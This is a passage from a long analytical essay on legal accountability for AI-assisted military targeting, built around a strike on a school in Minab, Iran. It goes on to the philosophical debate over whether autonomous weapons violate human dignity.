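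The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* takes a middle position, arguing that failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. The article considers the failures at Minab so obvious that the targeting staff could hardly deny accepting the risk. That inference is strong if the staff saw recent satellite images, but much weaker if they saw only a database entry and a recommendation.

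Software makes this element harder to prove because it can hide reasons for doubt. An officer who sees a playground in a photograph has a reason to stop. If she sees only a label and a confidence score of 90%, she can say she trusted the score, even if the software was usually wrong.

Error rates raise another problem. Suppose a commander orders 200 strikes, knowing that 3% of approved targets are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike is 1 − 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 99.8%, which looks like virtual certainty. But prosecutors charge people over particular attacks, and the risk in each was only 3%. If near-certainty about a whole campaign were enough, almost any commander in a long war would be guilty, with or without AI.

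The ICC also needs jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor Iran had ratified the Rome Statute at the time of the Minab strike. The court could try someone for the strike only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred the case.

National military law may be more useful. *When Intelligence Fails* (Just Security), quoted in *Minab revisited* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2026), calls Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice a more realistic route. A prosecutor would have to prove that the accused had a legal duty and culpably neglected it, but not that they meant to hit a school. But the conviction would be only for neglecting a duty, and the military that carried out the strike would decide whether to prosecute.

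### Can software be a subordinate?

Command responsibility might seem to solve the problem of the honest reviewer, because it covers superiors who should have known about a crime. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if four conditions hold:

1. Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
2. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly.
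3. The commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to do so.
4. The commander failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it, or to refer it for investigation.

"Should have known" is a much lower standard than virtual certainty. But if the reviewer made an honest mistake, she committed no crime, so the first condition isn't met. Software can't commit one either, because it has no criminal intent.

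Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander would then answer for a system under their control even if it was highly autonomous. They would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as possible commanders. Their second idea, the "digital co-perpetrator", would make people liable if they knowingly relied on AI in ways that made unlawful outcomes more likely. They believe courts could adopt both ideas without new treaty rules.

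The proposal is aimed at people with real influence. A commander who sets a quota and ignores a high error rate may do more to cause wrong strikes than anyone at a screen. But to apply the proposal, judges would have to attribute intent to a program or drop the requirement that a subordinate commit a crime. Article 22 of the statute requires them to interpret crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy, and treating a program as a "digital subordinate" looks very much like an analogy. States could amend the statute to avoid this objection, but it would still be odd to call a programmer a commander when she has no authority over the army and cannot stop a strike.

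### State responsibility and the duty to investigate

A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Attribution is rarely difficult, since an army's acts are the acts of its state, whatever software the army uses. Nobody has to prove that a particular officer had a guilty mind. But a mistake is not necessarily a breach, because the law requires feasible precautions rather than perfect results.

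A ruling that predates current AI systems shows how such a claim can succeed. After their war of 1998–2000, Eritrea and Ethiopia set up a claims commission. One case concerned Eritrean aircraft that bombed the area around a school in the Ethiopian town of Mekele. The commission held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions, though it did not find that Eritrea had targeted civilians deliberately. It considered the possibility that the aircraft's computers held wrong target data, and concluded that this would also show a lack of essential care.

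With AI, the difficult element is what counts as feasible. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) argues that the law forbids commanders to rely on a system that judges targets less well than their available staff, and may require them to use one that does better. To apply this test, a claimant would need error rates for both the system and the staff. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) points out that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. The defendant probably holds any records that would help.

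Finding a court is usually the greater obstacle. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent. In 2012 it confirmed that states are immune in foreign courts for what their armed forces do in war, even when the violations are serious. American courts have also been reluctant to hear such claims. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim over the 1998 US missile attack on a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory. The owners said the US government had wrongly linked the factory to terrorism and chemical weapons, but the judges held that the case raised a political question that courts should not decide.

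States must also investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces. This duty may not cover every mistaken strike, and it does not generally require states to publish their findings. A military can therefore decide early that a strike was an accident and close the case without showing outsiders how its software contributed.

### Claims against companies

Victims who cannot sue an army might sue its suppliers. A product liability claim requires them to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. With targeting software, they would have to establish which version was running and separate the software's faults from errors in the data and errors made by users. Palantir has said that it is not responsible for the data underlying Maven.

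In the United States, contractors also have strong legal protection. The families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the government and companies that helped build the Aegis system used by the USS Vincennes. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both in *Koohi v. United States*. The government was immune because the claims arose from combat, and the court held that the policy behind that immunity also barred the claims against the companies.

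The Supreme Court had already recognised a separate defence in 1988. It protects suppliers whose equipment met reasonably precise, government-approved specifications, provided they warned the government of dangers it did not know about. The defence suits an aircraft door better than a model whose behaviour nobody specified in detail. The warning requirement also gives suppliers a reason to disclose a model's limits, but a disclosure somewhere in the documentation may satisfy a court without helping a busy officer.

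### A wrong target approved in good faith

In the earlier example, an outdated database listed a clinic as a warehouse. The head of the database had skipped the yearly checks, the commander had set an excessive quota, and the reviewer approved the software's recommendation in good faith. Suppose that their state has joined the Rome Statute and the First Additional Protocol.

| Route | Result | Reason |
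|---|---|---|
| War crime charge against the reviewer | Fails | She believed that the building was a warehouse. |
| War crime charge against the commander | Fails, unless recklessness is enough | He knew that haste would cause mistakes, but not that this target was a clinic. |
| Command responsibility | Fails | No subordinate committed a war crime. |
| Military discipline | Survives | The head of the database neglected a known duty, and the commander may have done so too. |
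| State responsibility | Survives, if a court has jurisdiction | The army skipped a feasible check. |
| Product liability | Probably fails | The developer can point to the bad data, the warning in the manual and, in the US, contractor immunity. |

A similar German case involved no AI. In 2009 Colonel Georg Klein ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz, Afghanistan. He relied on an informant who said only insurgents were present, but the strike killed many civilians. German prosecutors dropped the case because Klein had believed no civilians were there. German courts rejected the relatives' compensation claims, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany's investigation had been adequate. Klein's defence would have been much the same if software had replaced the informant.

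In the other version of the clinic case, where everyone did their job well and the software still failed, the state probably wouldn't be legally responsible either, because the army took every feasible precaution. The patients' families would have no legal claim unless the law required the state to pay even when it was not at fault.

### Do weapons reviews cover this software?

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but only a minority are known to have a formal review process, and they seldom publish the results. The United States has not joined, though its military reviews new weapons under its own policy.

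An autonomous weapon clearly needs a review, but decision-support software is a harder case. It does not fire anything, so a state may argue that it is neither a weapon nor a means or method of warfare. One sensible test would be whether the software materially affects which targets an army attacks. Under that test, a program that ranks buildings would need a review, but one that only stores maps would not. Hudson reports that a House defence bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that materially influence target development or recommendations to attack. That would help close the gap in US policy, but it would not settle what Article 36 requires of other states.

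Software updates create a second gap. A significant change to a weapon generally calls for a new review, but a supplier may change the software every few weeks, and lawyers cannot review each version from scratch. Armies could agree in advance which changes trigger a review, such as a new type of target, a new source of data or a drop in test performance.

The reported error at Minab was in a database entry, so even a thorough review of the software might have missed it. West suggests that commanders should know how often a system's data are updated and how it weighs old information against new. A reviewer who asked those questions about the whole system could have found the weakness without knowing which building it would affect.

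### Proposals for reform

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states pay for civilian harm without proof of fault. In 2016 she applied the idea to serious violations of humanitarian law by autonomous weapons, and she later extended it to civilian harm in war generally, including harm from lawful attacks. Her scheme would cover the clinic even if everyone had taken care, and the families would not have to explain how the software worked.

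States have accepted liability without fault for damage that falling space objects cause on the ground. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after one of its nuclear-powered satellites broke up over the country in 1978. But states have much less reason to agree to such a rule for war, where the compensation could be enormous and the claimants may be citizens of an enemy state.

Payment might also do little to deter a rich state. At $100,000 for each death, the 157 deaths at Minab would cost $15.7 million, less than eight Tomahawk missiles at $2 million each. Some critics of no-fault liability worry that it would put a price on killing. If it applied only to autonomous weapons, it could push armies towards older weapons that kill more civilians. Crootof's broader version avoids that problem, since a state would have to pay no matter which weapon it used.

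A recklessness standard would punish individuals instead. The Asser Institute's *New publication Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* describes Bo's proposal to read the intent requirement for unlawful attacks as including recklessness and dolus eventualis. This would make it easier to prosecute the clinic's commander, who knew that his quota was dangerous, while sparing the reviewer, who did not know of the risk. The rule against interpreting crimes broadly is again an obstacle. Commanders may object that every attack involves some conscious risk to civilians, so courts would have to decide which risks were unjustified. People may also avoid learning about a system's faults if ignorance protects them.

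Mandatory investigation and disclosure would help with almost every route to accountability, because each depends on evidence that the military holds. States could agree to investigate any credible report of grave civilian harm and to publish what role the software played. Since they would object that disclosure helps the enemy, an independent body with security clearance could examine the full record and publish a shorter account. *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Trumbull, 2026) argues that this law is not suited to giving the public the legal clarity it wants immediately after an attack. An army could still publish basic facts early and the legal conclusion later.

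Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule" to limit further harm without waiting for anyone to prove a crime. After credible evidence of grave harm, the military would have to suspend use of the system for comparable missions. Independent reviewers would examine the data and how the strike was approved, and the military would tell the public what part the software had played. Hudson borrows the idea from software engineering, where a team that exceeds an agreed level of failure stops releasing new versions until it has fixed the problem.

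A suspension could backfire if staff switched to a slower, more error-prone method, or if an enemy staged evidence of civilian deaths to get a useful system suspended. Someone would also have to decide which missions were comparable. After Minab, for example, a narrow suspension could have covered buildings whose records nobody had recently checked, while still allowing the software to be used against missiles in flight.

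### Is enforcement the real problem?

West considers fears of an accountability gap "overblown". In her view, command responsibility and state responsibility can deal with AI at least as well as with other weapons. For her, the important questions are whether the commander understood the system, used it as intended and within the law, and responded properly when something went wrong. She accepts that there may be nobody who is criminally liable for an unforeseeable software error, but notes that the state may still be responsible.

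Kevin Jon Heller, another legal scholar, adds that criminal law has always excused some mistakes. As Bo describes his argument, a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no war crime, so AI creates a new problem only if it widens the existing gap.

Bo replies that nobody should treat the existing gap as inevitable. Calling a death a mistake can conceal faults throughout the targeting process, and each person involved can blame someone else's part. She wants the law to address human and machine errors together. That is easier in a claim against a state than in a criminal trial, where the court must decide what one defendant did and knew.

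Recent American practice supports the complaint about enforcement. After the 2015 strike on a hospital in Afghanistan, the military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. After the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, it punished nobody. In the clinic case, better enforcement would have exposed the skipped checks and made the state's responsibility easier to establish, but it would not have convicted the honest reviewer, or her commander under the ICC's current standard. West's view is therefore most persuasive for cases of ordinary negligence and least persuasive for cases where nobody was to blame but people still want a criminal conviction or compensation.

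### Few cases and little evidence

In May 2025 Bo wrote that there had been no prosecutions for war crimes involving autonomous weapons or AI-enabled targeting. The war in Iran has since led to legal claims, but apparently none that tests the role of AI. *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reported in November that the government had submitted evidence about Minab to courts in those countries. State immunity is likely to be an early obstacle. Later that month, families and survivors testified at a first civil hearing in Tehran, according to Press TV's *'They never came home'* (2026). An Iranian court may order compensation, but it cannot easily make the United States pay or disclose what Maven showed its users.

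A US lawsuit over military strikes with no known AI element may offer some guidance. Relatives of two Trinidadians killed at sea brought what is thought to be the first wrongful death case over the Trump administration's attacks on boats (*Families of 2 men killed in boat strike sue Trump administration*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, January 2026). A ruling could show how far American judges will examine the legality of a military campaign, though different statutes govern deaths at sea.

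Shabibi describes a claim by Barakat, the farm worker injured in Syria in 2019. It may be the closest thing to a test of AI-assisted targeting, but the US military itself rejected the claim, and its decision set no legal precedent.

Legal scholars have to work from hypothetical cases, older accidents and press reports. A few decided cases would show whether judges treat a confidence score as a reason to trust a target identification or as a warning of risk. Disclosed investigations would show how often someone ignored a known fault. Published weapons reviews, even with secret details removed, would show whether armies examine decision-support software at all, and what they do when a supplier changes it.

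## Does killing by machine violate human dignity?

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine that selects a person to kill violates that person's dignity, partly because they use the word for at least six different arguments. In most of them, human dignity means the worth that people have because they are human, whatever they have done. Enemy soldiers have it too, including those an army may lawfully kill. The arguments capture much of what people find disturbing about killing by machine, but most do not clearly show that it is worse than killing with artillery, mines or long-range missiles.

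The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) noted that opponents of these weapons were turning to objections, such as dignity, that do not depend on what the technology can do. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends this approach, because campaigning only against harm to civilians implies that machines may freely kill soldiers. But Koch points out in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics* that dignity is not an empirical property, so no measurement can detect a violation.

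Critics therefore need to explain why killing by machine violates human dignity. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, warns that merely asserting a threat to dignity assumes what they have to prove. Their argument may also apply to artillery and mines, since artillery crews rarely see the people they kill and a mine explodes under whoever steps on it. If it does, critics must either accept that those weapons violate dignity too or explain what makes autonomous weapons different.

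### Killing people as data

The South African human rights lawyer Christof Heyns was the UN's investigator of unlawful killings from 2010 to 2016. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, objects that an autonomous weapon reduces its targets to the zeros and ones of digital code. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each person has a claim that others treat them as a separate and irreplaceable individual.
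2. An autonomous weapon attacks people because sensor data about them match a profile.
3. So it treats them as interchangeable objects and violates their dignity.

Some states have taken up Heyns's reasoning in the UN talks, according to the ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which questions the claim that killing by machine violates human dignity.

The second premise also describes much of what soldiers do. A rifleman may shoot someone knowing only that they wear an enemy uniform, and the law permits this because it makes fighters targets for their role, regardless of their personal merits. An artillery officer who shells a trench knows even less about the people in it. Unless these attacks also violate dignity, the wrong in killing by machine must come from something other than sorting people by type.

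Drawing on the philosopher Peter Asaro, Heyns argues that killing by machine violates dignity because no person deliberates over the decision. Asaro holds that people may kill in war only if they have applied their minds to the decision, and that nobody can delegate a power they don't have. A commander has no authority to kill without deliberating, so they cannot give that authority to a machine. A killing that only a machine decided on is therefore arbitrary, however accurate it was.

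Under this argument, artillery is permissible because the officer can consider whether to shell a particular trench that day. Mines are not, because nobody considers their victims, though many opponents of mines would welcome that conclusion. Guided missiles are a harder case. MacIntosh compares autonomous weapons to "fire-and-forget" missiles, which reach their target without further guidance. Critics want a person to decide just before the weapon kills, while there is still a chance to reconsider, but the crew of a fire-and-forget missile gives up that chance at launch.

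Heyns replies that the real problem is deciding in the abstract. He compares autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty, where a legislature rules in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die and no judge may consider the particular case. He also cites a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court, which struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down. The court held, among other things, that this would violate the passengers' dignity.

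The German case is a doubtful analogy. The court found no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane with only attackers on board, because the attackers would be responsible for their own situation. Enemy fighters in a battle resemble those attackers more than they resemble the passengers. The analogy works better for civilians whom a weapon kills incidentally.

Heyns also requires less deliberation than his examples suggest. He accepts that people need not deliberate over every release of force, and he could even imagine meaningful human control where they only write the original program and keep a real power to override the machine. But someone who writes a program in advance is deciding in the abstract, which is what he objected to in the mandatory death penalty. Deliberation about the particular case would therefore depend mostly on the power to override, which helps only if someone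 is watching and has time to use it.

### Mercy and the value of a life

In December 1943 a German fighter pilot, Franz Stigler, came upon a badly damaged American bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, a high military honour, but he escorted it to safety instead. Heyns uses the story to show that an attack normally has to be lawful and a person has to judge it warranted in the particular case. An autonomous weapon removes the second requirement.

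On this argument, people facing death have a claim to at least the possibility of mercy, and a machine cannot show mercy because it does not understand what a life is worth. If both premises are true, killing by machine wrongs the victim even when a soldier would also have fired. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, similarly describes the problem as violence by a non-conscious thing against a conscious being.

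Like an autonomous weapon, a shell in flight cannot show mercy. Heyns admits that people under attack in modern war often have no real chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity, but says that until now they could still hope. That hope is very slim for someone beneath a bomber at night. The bomber's crew could refuse to fly, but a commander could also refuse to launch an autonomous weapon. Autonomous weapons remove the chance that someone who has seen the particular victim will show mercy, but long-range weapons had already removed much of that chance.

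Designers could also build in restraint, such as a rule against attacking anyone who is running away, even where the law would allow the attack. People saved by this rule would survive just as the bomber's crew did, although nobody had shown them mercy. Heyns's argument works only if a human's choice to spare people matters in addition to their survival.

A person's freedom to go beyond the rules is also dangerous, because some soldiers use it to take revenge. In a 2023 article, Heller argued that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised human who sees accurately, thinks rationally and resists anger. Schwarz and Renic replied in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025). The mercy argument can still hold if Heller is right, because it requires only that a person *could* relent. But the rarer mercy is, the less the victim loses when a machine replaces the soldier.

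### Respect between enemies

Robert Sparrow, whose argument about responsibility gaps came up earlier, has also examined dignity under the name of respect. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, starts from an essay on war by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel held that whatever we intentionally do to other people, even killing them, we must direct at them as persons. Applied to autonomous weapons, this gives the following argument:

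1. Killing in war is compatible with respect only if it takes place within a relationship between persons, in which the killer acknowledges the other's humanity and considers whether they are liable to attack.
2. When an autonomous weapon decides to attack, no person stands in that relationship to the victim.
3. So the killing is disrespectful even if the victim is a legitimate target.

Sparrow himself compares autonomous weapons with cruise missiles and mines. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away probably does not know who will die. When soldiers lay a mine, its victim has not yet been determined. If the relationship can exist in those cases, it can also exist between the officer who launches an autonomous weapon and the people it kills. He adds that the comparison may instead make us more uneasy about mines.

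The second premise is true only if the weapon is itself an agent that comes between the officer and the victim. Sparrow has doubts about this for at least some of the weapons that militaries are planning. But he notes that defenders of autonomous weapons are inconsistent, since they praise the machine's complex decisions and then call it a mere tool.

Sparrow also makes an argument that treats the robot as a tool and objects to what using it expresses. He argues that respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it shows contempt for the dead person's humanity. If most people regard sending a robot to kill someone as contemptuous, then an army that does so expresses contempt. Defenders of these weapons reply that a missile kills in the same way whether a helicopter or a robot fires it. Sparrow answers that the weapon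 used by the officer who sends the robot is the whole robot, not just the missile.

The appeal to convention withstands the comparison with artillery because it needs only a difference in public attitudes. But since the wrong depends on those attitudes, it would disappear if people got used to killer robots. The argument also depends on how much one can infer from opinion surveys. Sparrow concedes that this makes the case "(much) weaker" than critics might like, though he thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty.

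In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins look for a difference between killing by machine and killing by a distant gunner that does not depend on public opinion. They describe an implicit contract between soldiers, who give up their right not to be attacked only to other human beings, because humans can understand the value of a life. On this view, an army breaks the contract when it sends a machine to kill enemy soldiers, but not when it uses a distant gunner, who is a party to the contract.

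The contract argument is probably the neatest answer to the comparison with artillery, but the contract is hard to define. Nobody signed it, and many conscripts had no choice about fighting. It is unclear why its unwritten terms would exclude autonomous weapons but allow a fire-and-forget missile. The argument also adds nothing for civilians, who never gave up their right.

### Killing for the right reasons

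One of the two objections to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a set of rules for a computer to follow. This objection depends on the technology more than it seems to, since many AI systems now learn from examples and do not need a complete set of written rules.

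Their other objection would apply even to a machine that always made the right decision. They imagine a sociopathic soldier who kills only legitimate targets but does not care about the harm he does. Many people feel it would be wrong to send him to war if someone else could go. If that is because he does not act for the right reasons, the same objection applies to a machine, which cannot act for moral reasons at all.

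Neither a missile nor an autonomous weapon has reasons for killing, but the person who fires a missile can have good reasons for attacking that particular target. The commander who launches an autonomous weapon may have good reasons for the mission, though not for killing a particular person. In this respect, autonomous weapons differ from guided missiles but resemble mines.

It is unclear how much a killer's reasons matter. Suppose a sociopath is the best shot in the army and harms the fewest bystanders. The people in a village the army is about to attack might well prefer him to a compassionate soldier with poor aim. We can think something is wrong with sending the sociopath and still think sending the compassionate soldier would be worse.

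### What systematic killing does to those who run it

Most of these arguments focus on the victim. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, are equally concerned about the people who run the system. They argue against the view that killing becomes more moral when machines make it precise and unemotional, and they draw on the history of systematic killing:

1. When an organisation sorts people into categories and kills them by routine, it comes to value its victims less, and its staff lose some of their capacity to act as moral agents.
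2. Autonomous weapons reproduce this process and sometimes intensify it.
3. So they do moral damage to both sides, even if they attack only legitimate targets.

Utrecht University's summary of the article lists Nazi practices of classifying people among its historical comparisons. One clear difference is that the Nazis murdered people whom nobody had any right to attack, so efficiency made the crime larger. The history may still show how routine dulls participants' consciences.

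The comparison with other weapons does little to undermine Renic and Schwarz's argument, which does not depend on autonomous weapons being unique. Bomber crews and drone operators may suffer the same damage. The argument's first premise is also partly empirical, unlike most claims about dignity, so research on moral injury and on how operators regard their targets could support or weaken it.

The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* asks whether "dehumanizing war" would be bad if it reduced cruelty and pain. The phrase can mean removing people from the fighting or treating people as less than human. An army could do the first without the second, for instance by sending a robot that takes prisoners where frightened soldiers would have fired. Renic and Schwarz fear that in practice removing people from the decision to kill leads armies to devalue their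 targets.

### Why sceptics doubt the dignity argument

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher calls human dignity an "integrative and open concept" and warns against stretching it too far. In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016), he sees little reason why victims should care whether the aircraft that attacks them has a crew. Sharkey (2018) reviews the different meanings of dignity in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*. She accepts that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but says that other weapons and technologies do too. She therefore advises critics to argue from the law and the risk of more wars as well, rather than rely on dignity alone.

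Leonard Kahn argues in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* that people who want a ban on grounds of dignity must identify a property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always incompatible with dignity. They haven't agreed on one. An inability to understand death, for example, doesn't qualify because mines have it too. Kahn proposes restricting the weapons instead of prohibiting them. On his account, a weapon shows basic respect if it behaves as a responsible soldier would, which means attacking only when necessary, never intentionally harming civilians and keeping incidental harm to a minimum.

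Critics of autonomous weapons can reply that a wrong need not be unique to one kind of weapon. If mines and night bombing also fail to respect people, that is a reason to restrict them too, and a society can refuse to add to a practice it has not managed to abolish. This is a good reply, but it treats autonomous weapons as a continuation of what armies have done for a century. Campaigners usually make a stronger claim. In August 2026, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026). To defend such a line, campaigners need something like the property Kahn asks for.

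Kahn's standard considers only how the weapon behaves, so it assumes that the killer's understanding and reasons make no difference to respect, which is the point in dispute.

### Three strikes with the same outcome

Suppose an army kills three enemy fighters in a parked truck, far from any civilians. In each of three versions of this case, the same missile hits the truck at the same moment and the men die instantly.

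- **A person chooses.** An officer watches the truck on video for ten minutes, sees that the men are armed fighters and orders the strike.
- **A person approves.** Software marks the truck and gives it a score. The officer approves the strike after 20 seconds.
- **A machine chooses.** A commander sends an autonomous weapon to search the valley for armed vehicles for an hour, and it attacks the truck.

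| Argument | A person chooses | A person approves | A machine chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims as data | No objection | Objection if the score is all she considers | Objection |
| Deliberation | No objection | Objection if she approves by habit | Objection, unless the commander's limits were very narrow |
| Mercy | Possible | Possible, if she can see the men | Not possible after launch, unless someone is watching |
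| Respect between persons | Present | Weak | Absent if the weapon is an agent, otherwise between the commander and the men |
| Right reasons | Depends on hers | Depends on hers | The commander has reasons for the mission only |
| Effect on those who run it | Smallest risk | Grows with the number of approvals | Grows with the number of launches |

Someone who cares only about outcomes will see no difference between the three strikes. Supporters of the dignity arguments agree something is wrong with the third, but they should be almost as worried about the approval.

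Drinkall distinguishes two claims in the literature that help explain why. The status claim is that nobody may reduce a person to an object of calculation. The agency claim is that accountable people must deliberate about decisions that affect basic rights. The officer can satisfy the agency claim by thinking seriously before she approves the strike. The status claim is harder to satisfy, because the software turned the men into a score before she knew they existed. If she sees only the score, she has no more contact with them as people than the autonomous weapon does.

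Suppose the person approving a strike could spend another minute watching the targeted men on video. They are legitimate targets and she would approve the strike anyway, so the minute would change nothing. A good test of what someone believes about dignity is whether they think that minute has any moral value. Anyone who thinks it has none is concerned with accuracy or accountability rather than dignity.

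The order of the three strikes can also change. Heyns describes a military commander in a building full of civilians. A person identifies the commander as the target, and a weapon then enters the building by itself and attacks only him. Heyns thinks this could count as meaningful human control, partly because the weapon works in a confined space and strikes soon after launch. That attack involves more deliberation than a 20-second approval, even though the weapon acts alone at the end. A ban on only autonomous weapons could therefore prohibit a strike that these arguments allow and permit one that they condemn.

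### What if dignity costs lives?

Suppose that in some future campaign, soldiers would kill 500 enemy fighters and 100 civilians, while autonomous weapons would kill the same number of fighters and 60 civilians. No public evidence shows that such weapons exist, but the example illustrates the difference between two views of dignity. If dignity absolutely forbids killing by machine, the army must send the soldiers and accept 40 more civilian deaths. If dignity is one consideration among others, saving 40 civilians may well outweigh it.

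Heyns argues that dignity can bar autonomous weapons even if they might save lives. He points out that human rights law forbids torture even when it might save lives, and limits mass surveillance even when it might expose terrorist plots. He argues that the right to life protects a "dignified life" rather than mere biological existence. He also denies that the conflict is simply between civilians' lives and fighters' dignity, because autonomous weapons would also threaten accountability and the dignity of the people in whose name they kill. He adds that, in the long run, people would have less reason to prevent wars if machines did the killing.

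The comparison with torture is flawed. Refusing to torture prisoners spares them the torture, but refusing to use a machine does not spare the fighters, because soldiers kill them instead. The ban gives the fighters a more respectful death, but 40 civilians die as a result. Those civilians have dignity too, and it is hard to see how choosing the method that kills them respects it. Koch similarly asks whether weapons that kill instantly might reduce violations of dignity, since imprecise weapons left people to die slowly in many wars.

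Some writers would ask the civilians at risk which method of attack they prefer. According to Sparrow, one of these writers has argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's more destructive operations. Sparrow thinks such consent is coerced because the civilians are choosing between two threats. He is right that it cannot justify an attack, but an army that is going to attack anyway may still learn from it which method the civilians would choose.

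People who treat dignity as an absolute bar also have to specify exactly when a machine's choice of target violates it, since homing missiles already select among ships in a small area. People who treat it as one consideration among several avoid this problem, but they have to specify how much weight it gets. A modest version would use dignity to decide between methods expected to kill the same number of people. Even that would count against autonomous weapons for now, because nobody has shown that they spare civilians, although an army could reply that they protect its own soldiers.

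### Catholic and African accounts

Catholic teaching grounds dignity in the belief that God created human beings in his image. On this view, people cannot lose their dignity by behaving badly or ceasing to be useful, and an enemy has as much of it as anyone else. In June 2024 Pope Francis told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, an authoritative letter of church teaching, in May 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), he wrote that nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes" and that it must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". In August, he used his message for the next World Day of Peace to warn against transferring military decisions to AI, according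 to Kathpress' *Leo XIV. mahnt politische Verantwortung im KI-Zeitalter an*.

On 30 October, shortly before the Geneva conference, Leo said that AI "must be 'disarmed'", according to Silverman. He called for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" of decisions that affect life, freedom and the use of force. Oversight may be a weaker demand than control, since a supervisor can oversee decisions that others make. But the statement covers more than autonomous weapons. For example, an officer who approves a score she cannot explain is hardly exercising informed oversight.

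In his statements, Leo is clearer about what must stay human than about why. For a believer, the reason may be that killing is a matter of conscience, for which a person answers to God. A secular government would need another reason, probably one of the arguments above. Catholics also draw different practical conclusions. In *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI*, Albert (2026) describes his faith and his profession as being on opposite sides of a moral battlefield.

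Heyns wrote from what he called an African perspective, and African law gives his argument a firmer basis than European law would. Article 5 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights lists dignity as a separate right, which the European Convention on Human Rights does not. The commission that oversees the charter interprets the right to life as a right to a dignified life. It also holds that machines may select human targets only under meaningful human control. Heyns also cites a 1996 Indian Supreme Court ruling that the right to life includes dignity up to the moment of death.

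The commission bases its view partly on the communal value that the worth of one person's life is tied to the worth of other people's lives. This is close to ubuntu, a southern African idea that Heyns renders as "I am because we are". Chengeta traces ubuntu to pre-colonial Zimbabwe in *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate*. If personhood depends on relationships with others, a killing without any human relationship harms the killer's community as well as the victim. Ubuntu thus supports both Sparrow's concern about respect and Renic and Schwarz's concern about those who run the system.

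Some scholars would keep "humanity" out of the debate because they consider it too vague. Chengeta replies that the concept has influenced human rights law, humanitarian law and international criminal law. South African courts also apply a constitutional right to dignity. Courts can evidently apply vague concepts, but they do so case by case, and none has yet decided a case about an autonomous weapon.

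Heyns adds a political point that philosophical arguments tend to leave out. Rich states are likely to own these weapons, and people in poorer states are likely to face them. A battle in which one side sends machines and the other can only send people raises a question about equal worth, even if the machines attack nobody unlawfully. Artillery and air power have long given rich states a similar advantage, but people whom foreign armies have already bombed from a distance may not see that as a reason to accept these weapons too.

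### What remains conceptually unsettled

Philosophers have not settled whether someone can wrong a person in a way that the person never notices and that has no other effect. The law on corpses suggests that this is possible. But the relatives and communities of the dead care how an enemy treats the bodies, so the wrong may be partly to the living. If so, how relatives regard a death by machine would be relevant to whether it was undignified.

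It is also unclear what Asaro's argument requires a person to deliberate about before killing someone. It could be an individual, a truck, everyone in a valley or a type of target anywhere. Artillery officers usually think about a place and a time. If that is enough, a commander who sets tight limits for an autonomous weapon may meet the requirement too. If it isn't, much of ordinary warfare doesn't meet the requirement.

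Finally, several of the arguments depend on the premise that machines cannot understand the value of a life. Heyns says that machines, by their nature, never will. Others may think this depends on what engineers build, and if a machine could one day understand death and act for moral reasons, the arguments about mercy and right reasons would no longer apply to it. Critics turned to dignity because they wanted an objection that would hold however much the technology improved. To keep that objection, they would have to explain why killing requires a human being and not just any agent that understands death.

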